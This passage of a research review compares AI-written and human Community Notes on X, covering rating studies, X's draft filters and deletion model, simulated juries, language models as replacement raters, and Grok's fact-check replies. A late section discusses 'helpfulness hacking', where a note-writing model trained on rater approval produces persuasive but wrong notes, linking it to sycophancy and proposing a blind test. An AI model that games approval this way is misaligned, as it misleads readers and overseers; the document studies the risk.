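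The study compares the AI writer's 1,614 notes from November 2025 to January 2026 with 1,332 notes that people wrote on 814 of the same posts. It covers 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters and leaves out notes by other AI writers.

Li and Bakker classified raters with a rater factor below −0.15 as left-leaning and those above 0.15 as right-leaning. They then calculated the average share of "helpful" ratings that a note received from each group.

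| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

They also fitted a model to the individual ratings, scored 1, 0.5 or 0 as in X's own algorithm. The model allows for some raters being more generous and some notes being better than others. It also lets the AI advantage vary with the rater factor, *f*:

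**AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²**

An AI note scores 0.104 higher than a human one, or about ten percentage points, with a rater in the middle, where *f* is zero. The advantage is almost the same at −0.5 (0.100) but only 0.013 at +0.5, and under the formula, human notes score higher beyond about +0.55. In a simpler version with three groups of raters, the AI advantage is 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 on the left and 0.012 on the right. Li and Bakker conclude that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes. The simple averages support this, but in the model, right-leaning raters have almost no preference.

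When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal in 71.0% of comparisons. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

The AI writer's advantage was largest on health (0.170) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (0.145), where good sources are easy to find. It was 0.113 on politics and 0.074 on international conflicts. On AI-generated content, which the writer had no tools to detect, the advantage was 0.031 and could be due to chance. The advantage was also larger on text posts (0.127) than on videos (0.086).

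Part of the AI notes' overall advantage may come from which human notes were included in the comparison. Li and Bakker don't mention removing notes that argue a post needs no correction. If those notes were included and got worse ratings than corrections, they would have lowered the human average.

### Better ratings but fewer visible notes

Although raters preferred the AI notes, only 13.07% of them reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. The main reason seems to be that the AI notes arrived late, because the AI writer had to wait for users to request a note. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and X's algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

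The difference shrinks or disappears when Li and Bakker compare notes that had similar exposure:

| Notes compared | AI notes that became Helpful | Human notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% of 1,614 | 18.0% of 1,332 |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% of 1,127 | 20.9% of 1,146 |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% of 680 | 27.0% of 858 |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% of 466 | 28.8% of 676 |
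| Written within an hour of each other on the same post | 21.6% of 190 | 22.8% of 215 |

The last row is the fairest test of timing, because the two kinds of note had almost the same median number of ratings (54 and 57). Requiring a minimum number of ratings is a cruder test, since a note may collect more ratings because it has become visible. The other rows also include some AI notes on posts where no person had written one. On posts with both kinds, among notes with at least 30 ratings, human notes had a small lead (27.0% against 23.9%) that could be due to chance.

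In their other analysis, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. They ran X's scoring algorithm on these ratings alone, and the average note score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the 0.40 a note needs to become Helpful. With so few ratings, only 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes reached Helpful status, and that difference was not significant.

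These tests suggest that the AI writer fell short on Helpful notes mostly because its notes arrived late. They don't show that its notes would have beaten human ones if they had been on time. On X's actual scores, the AI note beat the human note in 52.3% of pairs on the same post, but posts with more human notes supplied more pairs. When every post counts equally, the AI note won 46.4% of the time, with a margin of error that just includes 50%.

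A better average rating doesn't necessarily produce more Helpful notes, because a note must clear a high threshold to earn that status. Only 1.1% of the AI notes ended up Not Helpful, compared with 4.1% of the human ones, so part of the AI writer's better average may come from avoiding bad notes. Right-leaning raters' weak preference for the AI notes may also have limited how many became Helpful, since the bridging algorithm favors notes with support from both sides.

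### From a few notes to half of them

The R Street Institute studied all 423,915 notes in X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. AI writers wrote 31,464 of them, or 7.4%, but 13.9% of the Helpful ones. Their share of all notes rose from 0.2% in September to 12.7% in March. Spence Purnell, who wrote the study, expected that share to reach 10 to 20% by the middle of 2026.

It grew much faster than that. Indicator found that just eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. In June, according to Miller and colleagues, X's own Community Writer alone accounted for:

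- 41% of proposed notes
- 52% of Helpful notes
- 55% of views of Helpful notes
- 22% of contributors' ratings

These figures leave out collaborative notes, which Grok drafts, so they understate how much of the text on X comes from language models.

The Community Writer gets a large share of views partly because it now proposes notes early. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Li and Bakker's writer usually came second a few months earlier, when it could not use X's larger and faster feeds.

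AI and human writers often cover different posts. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had no proposed note from a person, 30% had none from an AI writer, and 28% had both. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and saw no need to write another. This may be true of some posts, but on others nobody would have written a note anyway.

Miller and colleagues also describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. People seem to be writing about as many notes as before. R Street counted roughly 60,000 to 70,000 human notes in each full month, and the June figures imply about 58,000 in four weeks from everyone except the Community Writer. But fewer of these notes may be reaching readers. The total number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them, everyone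 else wrote about 11% fewer Helpful notes per day than a year earlier. AI notes may be replacing human notes that would otherwise have become Helpful, or raters may have less time for human notes.

### Why the success rates differ

The published success rates seem to contradict one another. The table includes figures from *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025), which lists the ten contributors with the most Helpful notes between September and mid-November 2025. One was an AI writer and nine were people.

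| Source | Notes counted | AI notes that became Helpful | Human notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | All notes on posts their writer chose | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Only notes rated Helpful or Not Helpful | 92% | 81% |
| R Street Institute | All notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street Institute | Only notes rated Helpful or Not Helpful | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Miller and colleagues | Community Writer's submissions in June | 9.1% | – |
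| Miller and colleagues | Human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings | – | 10.4% |
| Mantzarlis | Notes by the ten leading contributors | 15.2% | 19.4% |

In Li and Bakker's data, people do better than the AI writer when every note is counted, but worse when only notes with a verdict are counted. The second measure leaves out most human and AI notes, because most never get a verdict. A writer can therefore score well on it by having few notes rated Not Helpful, even if most of its other notes stay hidden.

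Human notes became Helpful 18.0% of the time on the posts Li and Bakker's AI writer chose, about twice the rate R Street found for human notes across X. The periods overlap, so the difference probably comes mostly from the posts. X's feeds and quotas steer AI writers towards posts where a note is likely to succeed, while people also write about posts that hardly anyone will see. This explains how Li and Bakker's writer could have a higher success rate than 84.7% of human writers on X but a lower one than the people writing on the same posts.

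R Street found that AI notes about politics reached Helpful status more often than human ones (15.8% compared with 5.7%), and Purnell concludes that AI can extend corrections on contested topics. But the AI writers may have picked easier political posts, and the study doesn't compare AI and human notes on the same post.

R Street identified AI writers by their official enrolment, so its human group can include other automated accounts. CJR found one such account, Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, that had written more than 50,000 notes in a year warning about deceptive websites. The groups also differed in the kinds of notes they wrote. About 18% of notes in the human group classified the post as not misleading, while AI writers only wrote corrections. Even if none of those 18% reached Helpful status, excluding them would raise the human group's Helpful rate only from 8.9% to 10.9%, so this difference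 explains little of the gap between the groups.

Miller and colleagues recorded the status of June's notes on 30 June, so the newest ones had had only a day to collect ratings. The success rate R Street found for AI notes fell to 14.4% in March, probably for the same reason. The Community Writer also takes many posts from large feeds, where fewer users have asked for a note. This helps to explain why its success rate was half of what R Street found for AI writers earlier. Its rate was still about 1.6 times that of all other writers combined at the time, since it wrote 41% of the notes and 52% of those rated Helpful.

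The Community Writer deletes many failing notes before they can be rated Not Helpful, so a study that counted only notes with a verdict would miss many of its failures. Miller and colleagues therefore count deleted notes as low-quality outcomes. They also compare writers on "stable" notes, which are notes that have a verdict, have enough ratings to get one, or were deleted by the writer. Among these notes, the Community Writer had the highest Helpful rate, although its lead over other AI writers was barely statistically significant.

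Mantzarlis's ranking of contributors favours people who are unusually good at writing notes. One of them had written 69 notes, 53 of which were rated Helpful. The AI writer, Zesty Walnut Grackle, came first with 174 Helpful notes because it had written 1,143 notes, more than twice as many as anyone else. According to Miller and colleagues, Mantzarlis later found that AI writers had higher average and median success rates than human writers in general.

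Given these differences, the studies are reasonably consistent. AI writers succeed more often than the average human writer, partly because they choose better posts to write notes on. Researchers have compared only one AI writer with people on the same posts and with similar timing, and it did about as well as the people did.

### Savings in raters' time

AI notes use fewer ratings for each note that reaches the public. The R Street Institute counted 304 ratings per Helpful AI note and 908 per Helpful human note. Miller and colleagues found that 29% of the ratings on Community Writer notes went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for "top writers", a status that only 3.5% of active human writers had. Deleting failing notes early helps because raters stop spending time on them. But the choice of posts also affects these figures, so a model might not save as much rater time on the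 posts people choose.

Purnell estimates that 6,193 of the 7,040 neglected AI notes would become Helpful if raters gave them enough attention. This is far too optimistic, because it assumes a success rate of 88%, roughly the rate among notes with a verdict. By his own count, another 15,459 AI notes had already drawn ratings but were stuck because the raters disagreed along political lines. If those count as failures, only 26% of the AI notes that raters had properly considered became Helpful. At that rate, about 1,800 of the neglected notes would become Helpful.

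R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, also has an interest in a good result. Purnell uses the findings to argue against European-style rules on content moderation and for a federal law overriding state rules on AI. He says state rules would burden the small operators behind the most productive AI writers. But he acknowledges that he couldn't determine who ran the accounts, and DiResta reported in October that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the programme.

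### What AI notes get wrong

CJR found "numerous" AI notes that were inaccurate or lacked important context, but didn't estimate how common they were. One was the note that said Donald Trump's presidency ended in 2021, and another called him a "private citizen" during his second term. Raters kept both from the public. Zesty Walnut Grackle, which had written the false "No Kings" note, later corrected the error in a new note that included a screenshot of it.

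Many rejected AI notes are true but pointless. R Street describes one that correctly explained where a meme character came from, although the post was only making a joke. Another correctly stated a public figure's location at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussions there. Li and Bakker's AI note writer also sometimes took jokes, satire and opinions literally, even though it checked the replies.

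Raters can tag a note with reasons for their rating. When raters were at least partly critical of a note on the posts Li and Bakker studied, they called AI notes unnecessary 36.6% of the time and human notes 25.7% of the time. They were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%) or to complain of missing or unreliable sources.

R Street found a similar pattern: raters tagged the note as not needed in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. Purnell calls this a systematic weakness of AI writers. But AI notes received fewer "not helpful" ratings, so as a share of all ratings, the complaint was almost as common for human notes (15%) as for AI ones (16%). Raters can also use this tag to defend a misleading post they agree with.

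Quality varies between AI writers. In R Street's data, the seven that produced the most notes each had more than 86% of their decided notes rated Helpful. Two that wrote fewer notes had rates of only 31.6% and 46.2%, well below the human average. CJR also found large differences between bots in late 2025, although among rated notes, AI notes as a group did about as well as human ones. That early sample was small, as R Street counted only 1,749 AI notes in September and October.

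### Nine models on 332 posts

The studies above compare finished systems, so their results don't isolate the effect of the language model from that of the rest of the program. *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers* (Mahadevan, 2026) tested nine models directly. Each model wrote notes for 332 posts about US politics that already had a Helpful note, without being able to search for evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored each note from 0 to 5 for factual accuracy, style, neutrality and how likely raters would be to find it helpful, using the note that X's raters had approved as the reference.

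| Model | Factual accuracy | Predicted helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.94 | 2.44 |
| GPT-5 | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Grok-4-fast | 2.90 | 2.23 |
| Grok-4 | 2.85 | 2.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.65 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.14 | 1.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.05 | 1.37 |

The winning model also judged the notes. Mahadevan hid the models' names and shuffled the notes, but a model may still prefer writing that resembles its own. Comparing every draft with one approved note could also penalise a correct note that used different evidence. Because every post in the test had a Helpful note, the scores don't measure whether a model would recognise a post that needs no correction.

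Mahadevan then ran the same posts through his full bot, with its evidence search and filters. It wrote only six notes, and their average predicted helpfulness was 2.83, compared with 2.44 for Opus on its own. He concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. This is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it, because the bot had found clear evidence about those six posts, and Opus alone might also have scored well on them.

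In a second test, different models wrote notes from the same evidence. Each covered between 21 and 53 posts, and Opus scored highest again, at 3.19. On the posts that both Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered, Sonnet scored only 0.29 points lower at about a fifth of the price, so Mahadevan switched his bot to Sonnet. GPT-5-mini came last with 1.28, but human raters liked the notes it wrote for Li and Bakker, which is a reason not to rely too much on the judge's scores.

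Mahadevan tried to save money by training a small open model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on 3,237 Helpful notes, and its failure may be the most useful result for newsrooms. The model learned the form of a note, a direct correction that ends with a link, but it made up facts instead of drawing on the research that makes a note reliable. Its average accuracy score was 0.82, and rose only to 1.00 when the model was given evidence from the full bot.

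Mahadevan also estimated his bot's costs. With Opus as the writer, each attempt cost about $0.08 and the bot published a note on 1.8% of posts, or $4.40 per published note. He estimated a cost of about $8 per Helpful note by treating the judge's score as a success rate of more than 50%. If only 10 to 20% of the notes became Helpful, as in most of the studies above, each would cost $22 to $44.

### Helpfulness is not accuracy

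Raters can approve an inaccurate note or block an accurate one, as they did with the corrections about the Los Angeles vote count. So higher ratings for AI notes are only indirect evidence that they are more accurate.

Raters' "incorrect" tags are a slightly more direct measure of accuracy, and they show almost no difference between AI and human notes. In Li and Bakker's study, critical raters used the tag 24.0% of the time for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a gap that could be due to chance. The R Street Institute's figures for "not helpful" ratings are 31.9% for AI notes and 31.6% for human notes. But raters may call a true note incorrect for political reasons, or miss an error that takes research to find.

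AI notes cite better-known sources. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for credibility and factual reporting, and the AI writer's sources scored higher on both. However, the comparison covers only the notes that cited a rated source, which were 67.6% of the AI notes and 35.1% of the human ones. People cited X itself much more often than the AI did, in 18.7% of their notes. A link to X can be weak evidence, but it can also be the best available if it leads to the original video. A note that cites a reputable source can still be inaccurate if it misreports what the source says.

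The study that found 97% of vaccine notes accurate predates AI writers, and no comparable independent audit of AI notes appears to exist. The false notes that CJR described never became Helpful, so they don't show how often visible AI notes are wrong, and nobody has measured that. To measure it, fact-checkers would have to take a random sample of AI and human notes, which are already public, and check each note against its sources without knowing who wrote it.

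## Using models to predict or replace human ratings

Statistical models can predict how people will rate a note, and X uses such predictions to block drafts and delete notes that seem likely to fail. Researchers have also tested a simulated jury that picks the best of many drafts, and simulated crowds that judge claims without people. On X, a note still needs ratings from human contributors before the public sees it.

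### Filters and deletions on X

ClaimOpinion, the small model that grades new AI writers in X's entry test, is the simplest of these tools. It can recognise wording that raters tend to dislike, but it can't open a link or look anything up.

The Helpfulness Rejector, which screens the Community Writer's drafts, is a version of Grok that can search the web. According to Miller and colleagues, X trained it to predict whether a note on a particular post will become Helpful. The program runs it five times on each draft and sets a lower threshold for posts on which more users want a note. Because the Rejector can read the sources, it may detect errors in a note. But it is trained to predict approval, so its training doesn't favor rejecting a draft for an error that raters are likely to miss.

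The Deletion Model runs once people have started rating. It is a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns counts into a probability. It counts ratings and tags separately for raters with negative, neutral and positive rater factors, because three "not helpful" ratings from one political side may only reflect politics, while three from both sides suggest a bad note.

The Community Writer checks for new ratings every 60 seconds. After three or four ratings, it deletes a note only if the model is highly confident, and from the fifth rating it applies its standard threshold. A note usually needs at least five ratings to become Not Helpful and ten to become Helpful, so the Community Writer can delete a note before it has enough ratings for either status.

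Three ratings can mislead. If 60% of raters would find a note helpful and the rest would not, the first three would all reject it 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Miller and colleagues tested the model on past notes and found that its predictions improved as ratings accumulated, but nobody can see how later raters would have judged the notes it now deletes. X could find out by leaving a random sample of those notes in place.

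### Rewriting a note between ratings

Models make more of the decisions in collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and contributors help to revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes that X had produced by 5 May 2026, on 10,600 posts.

Before raters see a draft, the system automatically checks its language and style, along with a model's estimate of its accuracy. If the draft fails, the system can try again up to ten times. Repeated attempts can produce a better note, but they also give a bad one more chances to get through. If every attempt produced a wrong draft with an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance of one passing within ten attempts would be about 65%.

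Raters can suggest changes to a collaborative note, and a model selects which ones to use. It adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. Revised versions scored higher on average than first drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers and 9.0% of notes by people.

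A shortage of ratings is part of the reason. Each version of a note needs its own ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues propose using the changes in returning raters' ratings to predict how the other first-version raters would rate the new text. These predictions would count towards showing a note, whereas X's filters can only prevent a note from being shown.

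### Supernotes and the simulated jury

In *Supernotes* (2024), De, Baxter and colleagues used predicted ratings to choose a note. A Supernote merges several proposed notes that have not won enough support. In one example, a post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if he was re-elected. One proposed note said he had no authority to do so, and another said his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote combined the two points and kept both notes' links.

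GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes for each post, using different selections of the existing notes. A simulated jury then rated the candidates. To form a jury, the program drew raters at random from X's data. A neural network predicted each rater's rating from 1,026 numbers: 512 representing the post's text, 512 representing the note's, and the rater's leniency and rater factor. It was trained on 2.1 million real ratings.

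The program drew each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. If every juror had a 60% chance of finding a note helpful, about 60% of them would vote "helpful", whereas giving each juror their most likely rating would produce a unanimous vote in favour. Drawing the ratings at random cut the average error in the predicted note score from 0.16 to 0.09. The program then put the votes through X's bridging formula, removed candidates that were too long or opinionated or that had new links, and chose the remaining one with the highest score.

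The network scored an AUC of 0.85 on ratings it had not seen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jury as a whole picked the note with the highest real score on 76% of posts with two notes, 73% of those with three, and 49% of those with more. These results are much better than chance, but an average error of 0.09 is large when a note needs a score of about 0.40 to appear.

In the main experiment, 42 paid participants, split equally between the political left and right, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. They didn't know which was which, and they preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. They gave the Supernotes an average rating of 0.76 and the existing notes 0.58 on X's scale from 0 to 1.

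These results apply only to posts for which the jury predicted that the Supernote would score above 0.40 and higher than the best existing note. When De and colleagues calculated scores from the participants' ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32, too low for them to appear on X. Some shortfall was likely, because picking the highest of up to 100 imperfect predictions tends to select drafts that the jury has overrated. But each note also had only about five ratings, and X's formula pulls the scores of such notes towards zero, so the jury's predictions may have been more accurate than the gap suggests.

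A second experiment measured how much the jury helped. Twenty participants compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates from the same language model. They preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, which suggests that the jury helped, but much of the advantage over existing notes probably came from merging those notes.

Neither experiment checked whether the notes were accurate. The medical debt Supernote, for example, cited an article about a court ruling on student loans to support its claim about the limits of Biden's authority, so it repeated the first writer's legal inference. Using only existing links kept the model from adding bad sources, but no step checked whether those links supported the claims.

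### Can a model replace the crowd?

Early research on replacing paid annotators was encouraging. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared labels that GPT-3.5 and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers gave to tweets and news articles. The model was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and cost about a thirtieth as much. Two runs of the model at the default setting gave the same label in 91% of cases, compared with 56% for pairs of crowd workers.

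That study counted a label as correct if it matched the one that trained research assistants had agreed on. The tasks were to identify a text's subject, stance or framing, not to decide whether the text was true. The agreement figures for the model and for people also aren't directly comparable, because two runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, while two people make separate judgements.

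Newer models do well on this kind of work but don't always match people. De and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort the suggestions on collaborative notes and compared its labels with those of two researchers on 100 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers reached 0.95 with each other on how concrete a suggestion was, but only 0.64 and 0.61 with the model. The gap was smaller on the other two questions. The researchers had developed the categories together, which gave them an advantage.

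Judging claims is closer to what a replacement rater would do. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) simulated crowds with three small language models. They gave each simulated person an age, education, political position and other traits taken from participants in an earlier human study. Ten simulated people judged each of 70 political claims from 2022. Before judging a claim, each one chose a web page as evidence and read a summary of it.

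| Crowd | Right on true or false | Right on six labels | Agreement within the crowd on true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 of 70 | 41 of 70 | 0.881 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 of 70 | 30 of 70 | 0.845 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 of 70 | 33 of 70 | 0.933 |
| People | 62 of 70 | 33 of 70 | 0.154 |

The last column uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. Only Llama clearly beat the human crowd, and on the simpler question it led by five claims. The models also had help from people, because participants in the original study had found the web pages. All three models came out after 2022, so their training data may have included fact-checks of the claims.

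High agreement among the simulated people removes much of the benefit of asking a crowd, though Costabile and colleagues treat it as a strength. If 11 people are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of them will be right 92% of the time, but 11 copies of a model with the same accuracy will still be right only 70% of the time if they always give the same answer. The simulated people's political positions also made little difference to their answers. A bridging algorithm would therefore have little disagreement between political groups to work with, and a note's score would depend on little more than the model's own rating of it.

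### Simulated people and real disagreement

Models can have the opposite problem when they answer questions about opinions instead of facts. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the demographic and political profiles of real survey respondents and asked them the same questions. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also too closely linked. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, gave the most exaggerated results.

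Real partisans often depart from their party's line, and Community Notes relies on their doing so. In the earlier worked example of the bridging formula, a note with full support on one side needed support from about one in seven raters on the other to be shown. If simulated raters followed their party too closely, the note would lose those few supporters and stay hidden. No study here used simulated people to rate notes, so it's unclear whether they would disagree too much or too little.

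Making the answers more random weakens their link with party, but the same simulated person then gives different answers to the same question. With the usual remedies, one model's answers were only 33% to 59% as consistent as those of real people asked again ten days later. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person fixed values, a level of political interest and particular departures from the party line. On one survey, this brought consistency to 95% of the human level, though the pattern of opinions still differed from that of real people. *More Is Not More* (2026), an audit of ways to diversify simulated opinions, also found that the simulation's design mattered more than its scale.

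Raters also have to respond to new information, because a note may change what they think of a post. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested whether simulated people revise their beliefs after reading balanced arguments as real people do. All five frontier models failed to match real people, mainly on subjects tied to political identity, where raters most often fail to agree on notes.

The Supernotes jury avoids some of these problems because it was trained on real ratings instead of asking a model to simulate a Republican or a Democrat. But it represents each rater by only two numbers, leniency and rater factor, so it makes the same prediction for any two people who share both. It would probably also do poorly on a new dispute that divides people in an unfamiliar way. Even a perfect prediction reproduces the raters' mistakes. A jury that correctly predicted the deadlock over the Los Angeles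 vote count would have held back the accurate notes too.

### Human crowds that use models

Comparing models with people is getting harder because some of the people use models. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 paid participants in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of model use, such as pasted text. They estimated that under 10% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific had used a model for a written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. These figures include people who may only have used a model to polish their own answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds reported seeing model-written ones.

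If Mechanical Turk workers use chatbots to produce their ratings, a study that finds a model as good as those workers may be comparing one model with another. The Supernotes experiment guarded against this by showing posts as screenshots, which participants couldn't easily copy into a chatbot.

These figures are weak evidence about raters on X, who are unpaid and mostly click buttons. But some contributors do consult Grok. In Li and Bakker's data, 2.6% of human notes linked to Grok's pages on X. If raters also ask Grok whether a note is right, the model is influencing ratings that count as human. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

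### The case for human-only rating

The main argument for human-only rating, made by Li and colleagues, is that trust in a note depends on who approves it. If a company's model approved the notes, the programme would become another form of top-down fact-checking, which many users already distrust. Their proposal did not test this prediction about public trust.

Human raters may also catch mistakes that models share. X's tool for collaborative notes wrongly confirmed the Los Angeles rumour, and a model checking the draft against the same news sites could easily have approved it. People can know things that aren't online, and are often better at recognising that a post is a joke. New human ratings are also the only way to check whether a model's predictions are still accurate.

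The Los Angeles case also supports letting models decide, because the same raters left 51 correct notes hidden. A model that relied on the county's published results would probably have approved many of them. Reserving the decision for people therefore keeps some accurate corrections hidden, and it limits the programme to the number of notes volunteers can rate.

As a compromise, X currently lets models reject notes but not publish them. This is safer than letting them do both, because wrongly blocking a draft doesn't show readers anything false. But the models make most of the decisions. In June 2026, the Community Writer's filters stopped about five of every six drafts before anyone could rate them, so "human-only rating" applies only to the drafts that pass the filters.

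Li and colleagues suggest using models to help raters instead of replacing them. One model would produce the case against a note, checking for misquoted sources and missing evidence, and another would produce the case for it. The rater would read both and decide. This could make ratings better informed, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that these models could make the same errors as the models that write notes.

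### When approval becomes the goal

Li and colleagues also want to use ratings to train better note-writing models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. One model would predict how different kinds of raters would respond to a draft and combine the predictions into an expected score. They would then train the writing model to produce notes with higher expected scores. The Supernotes jury makes similar predictions but uses them only to choose among drafts.

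They warn that such a writer could learn "helpfulness hacking", producing notes that are polished and persuasive but wrong. They cite research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. The writer might also settle on a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high scores.

X already optimises for raters' approval, both in training CN Grok and in choosing which drafts to submit and which notes to delete. Some of the Community Writer's filters, such as the screenshot check, can also catch factual errors, but most of the selection favours notes that raters will like.

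Filtering drafts by predicted ratings can make notes more or less accurate, depending on how raters respond to errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and a filter passes 16% of the accurate ones. If raters usually notice errors, the filter might pass only 8% of the wrong drafts, and 2.6% of the notes it passes would be wrong. If errors make notes more convincing, it might pass 32% of the wrong drafts, and 9.5% of the notes it passes would be wrong. The second case is plausible because a flat denial can sound more convincing than an honest statement that the evidence is incomplete.

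The published evaluations of note writers don't show which case is closer to the truth. Miller and colleagues measured statuses, views and ratings, and the Supernotes experiments measured preferences. Li and Bakker didn't train their writer's models on ratings, so their writer provides only a weak test.

Their results are consistent with the worry that better sourcing impresses raters without making notes more accurate, though they don't prove it. AI notes averaged 36 words, against 27 for human notes, and cited more links. Raters who were at least partly positive praised the sources of AI notes more often (58.2% against 51.2%), but critical raters were no less likely to call AI notes incorrect.

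X could run a better test, because on some posts the Community Writer submits notes from both CN Grok and the standard Grok 4.20. Fact-checkers could check both notes without knowing which model wrote which. If CN Grok's notes got better ratings but contained more errors, that would be strong evidence of helpfulness hacking. If its notes were both better rated and more accurate, training on approval would be helping so far. With about 1,000 notes from each model, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 8%.

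Both models' notes pass through the same filters, so this comparison would test only the training. To test the filters, fact-checkers would also need a random sample of the blocked drafts. If the drafts that passed had more errors than the blocked ones, the filters would be selecting for persuasive mistakes. X would have to supply the blocked drafts, because the public data include only submitted notes.

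## Chatbots that answer fact-check requests in replies

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok in a reply to a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers publicly without the approval that a Community Note needs, before it is shown to the public, from people who usually disagree. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar account on X. Both bots answer far more questions than Community Notes does, but most of their answers get few views, and the bots still make serious mistakes with images and video.

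### How a reply differs from a note

When someone tags Grok, the model reads the question and the post above it, can search the web and X, and writes a short answer. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those containing one of a few common phrases such as "is this true". Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Anyone could ask at the time, but X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high.

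A chatbot's answer appears under the question, while a note appears directly under the post, so most people who see the post never see the answer. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes in a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months of replying on X. A few replies get far more attention. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply in about 183,000 conversations from 2025, compared with 54.5 for replies by people. Within the same conversation, Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer responses than people's.

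Each request gets its own answer, so a popular post can collect hundreds of answers that contradict one another. The answer can also change with the wording of the question. The Indian news site The Quint described a case in which Grok and then Perplexity judged a post comparing two states to be true. Perplexity's answer changed when another user worded the question differently, and a more detailed question produced a warning that the comparison might be misleading.

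Grok can also rate a post as true, whereas X's code displays only Community Notes that label a post misleading. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and rated 51.4% of them true. That share depends on Grok's own verdicts, but it suggests that many people who ask are doubting accurate posts. Contributors had written 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them.

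A visible note sometimes conflicts with Grok's reply. X displayed notes on 152 of the posts that Grok had called true. Claude Sonnet 5 classified the 171 notes on these posts and found that in 57% of them, the writer called the central claim false. In another 37%, the writer accepted the claim but objected to something else, such as the framing or missing context. In these cases, Grok and the note writer had answered different questions, and both could be right.

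### Fast answers to late questions

Grok answers quickly, but people often ask it to verify a post hours after the post appears. The median delay in Bobek and colleagues' data was 6.03 hours. By about that time, posts that later get a visible note have already received half of their early reposts.

Visible notes take much longer than Grok's replies. In the same data, the median first Helpful note appeared 21 hours after the post, and by then Grok had already answered a question about the post in 85.7% of cases. Wack and Warren found that requests preceded visible notes even more often in early 2026. Only 5.7% of the posts that eventually got a visible note had one before the first request in their sample, and the median note became visible 7.3 hours after that request.

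Contributors start writing notes at about the same time as other users start asking chatbots for fact-checks. For 45.5% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that had a note of any kind, contributors wrote the first note before the first request. The true share is probably lower, because a 10% sample usually misses the earliest request. Most of the delay in showing a note therefore comes after it is written, while raters decide whether to approve it.

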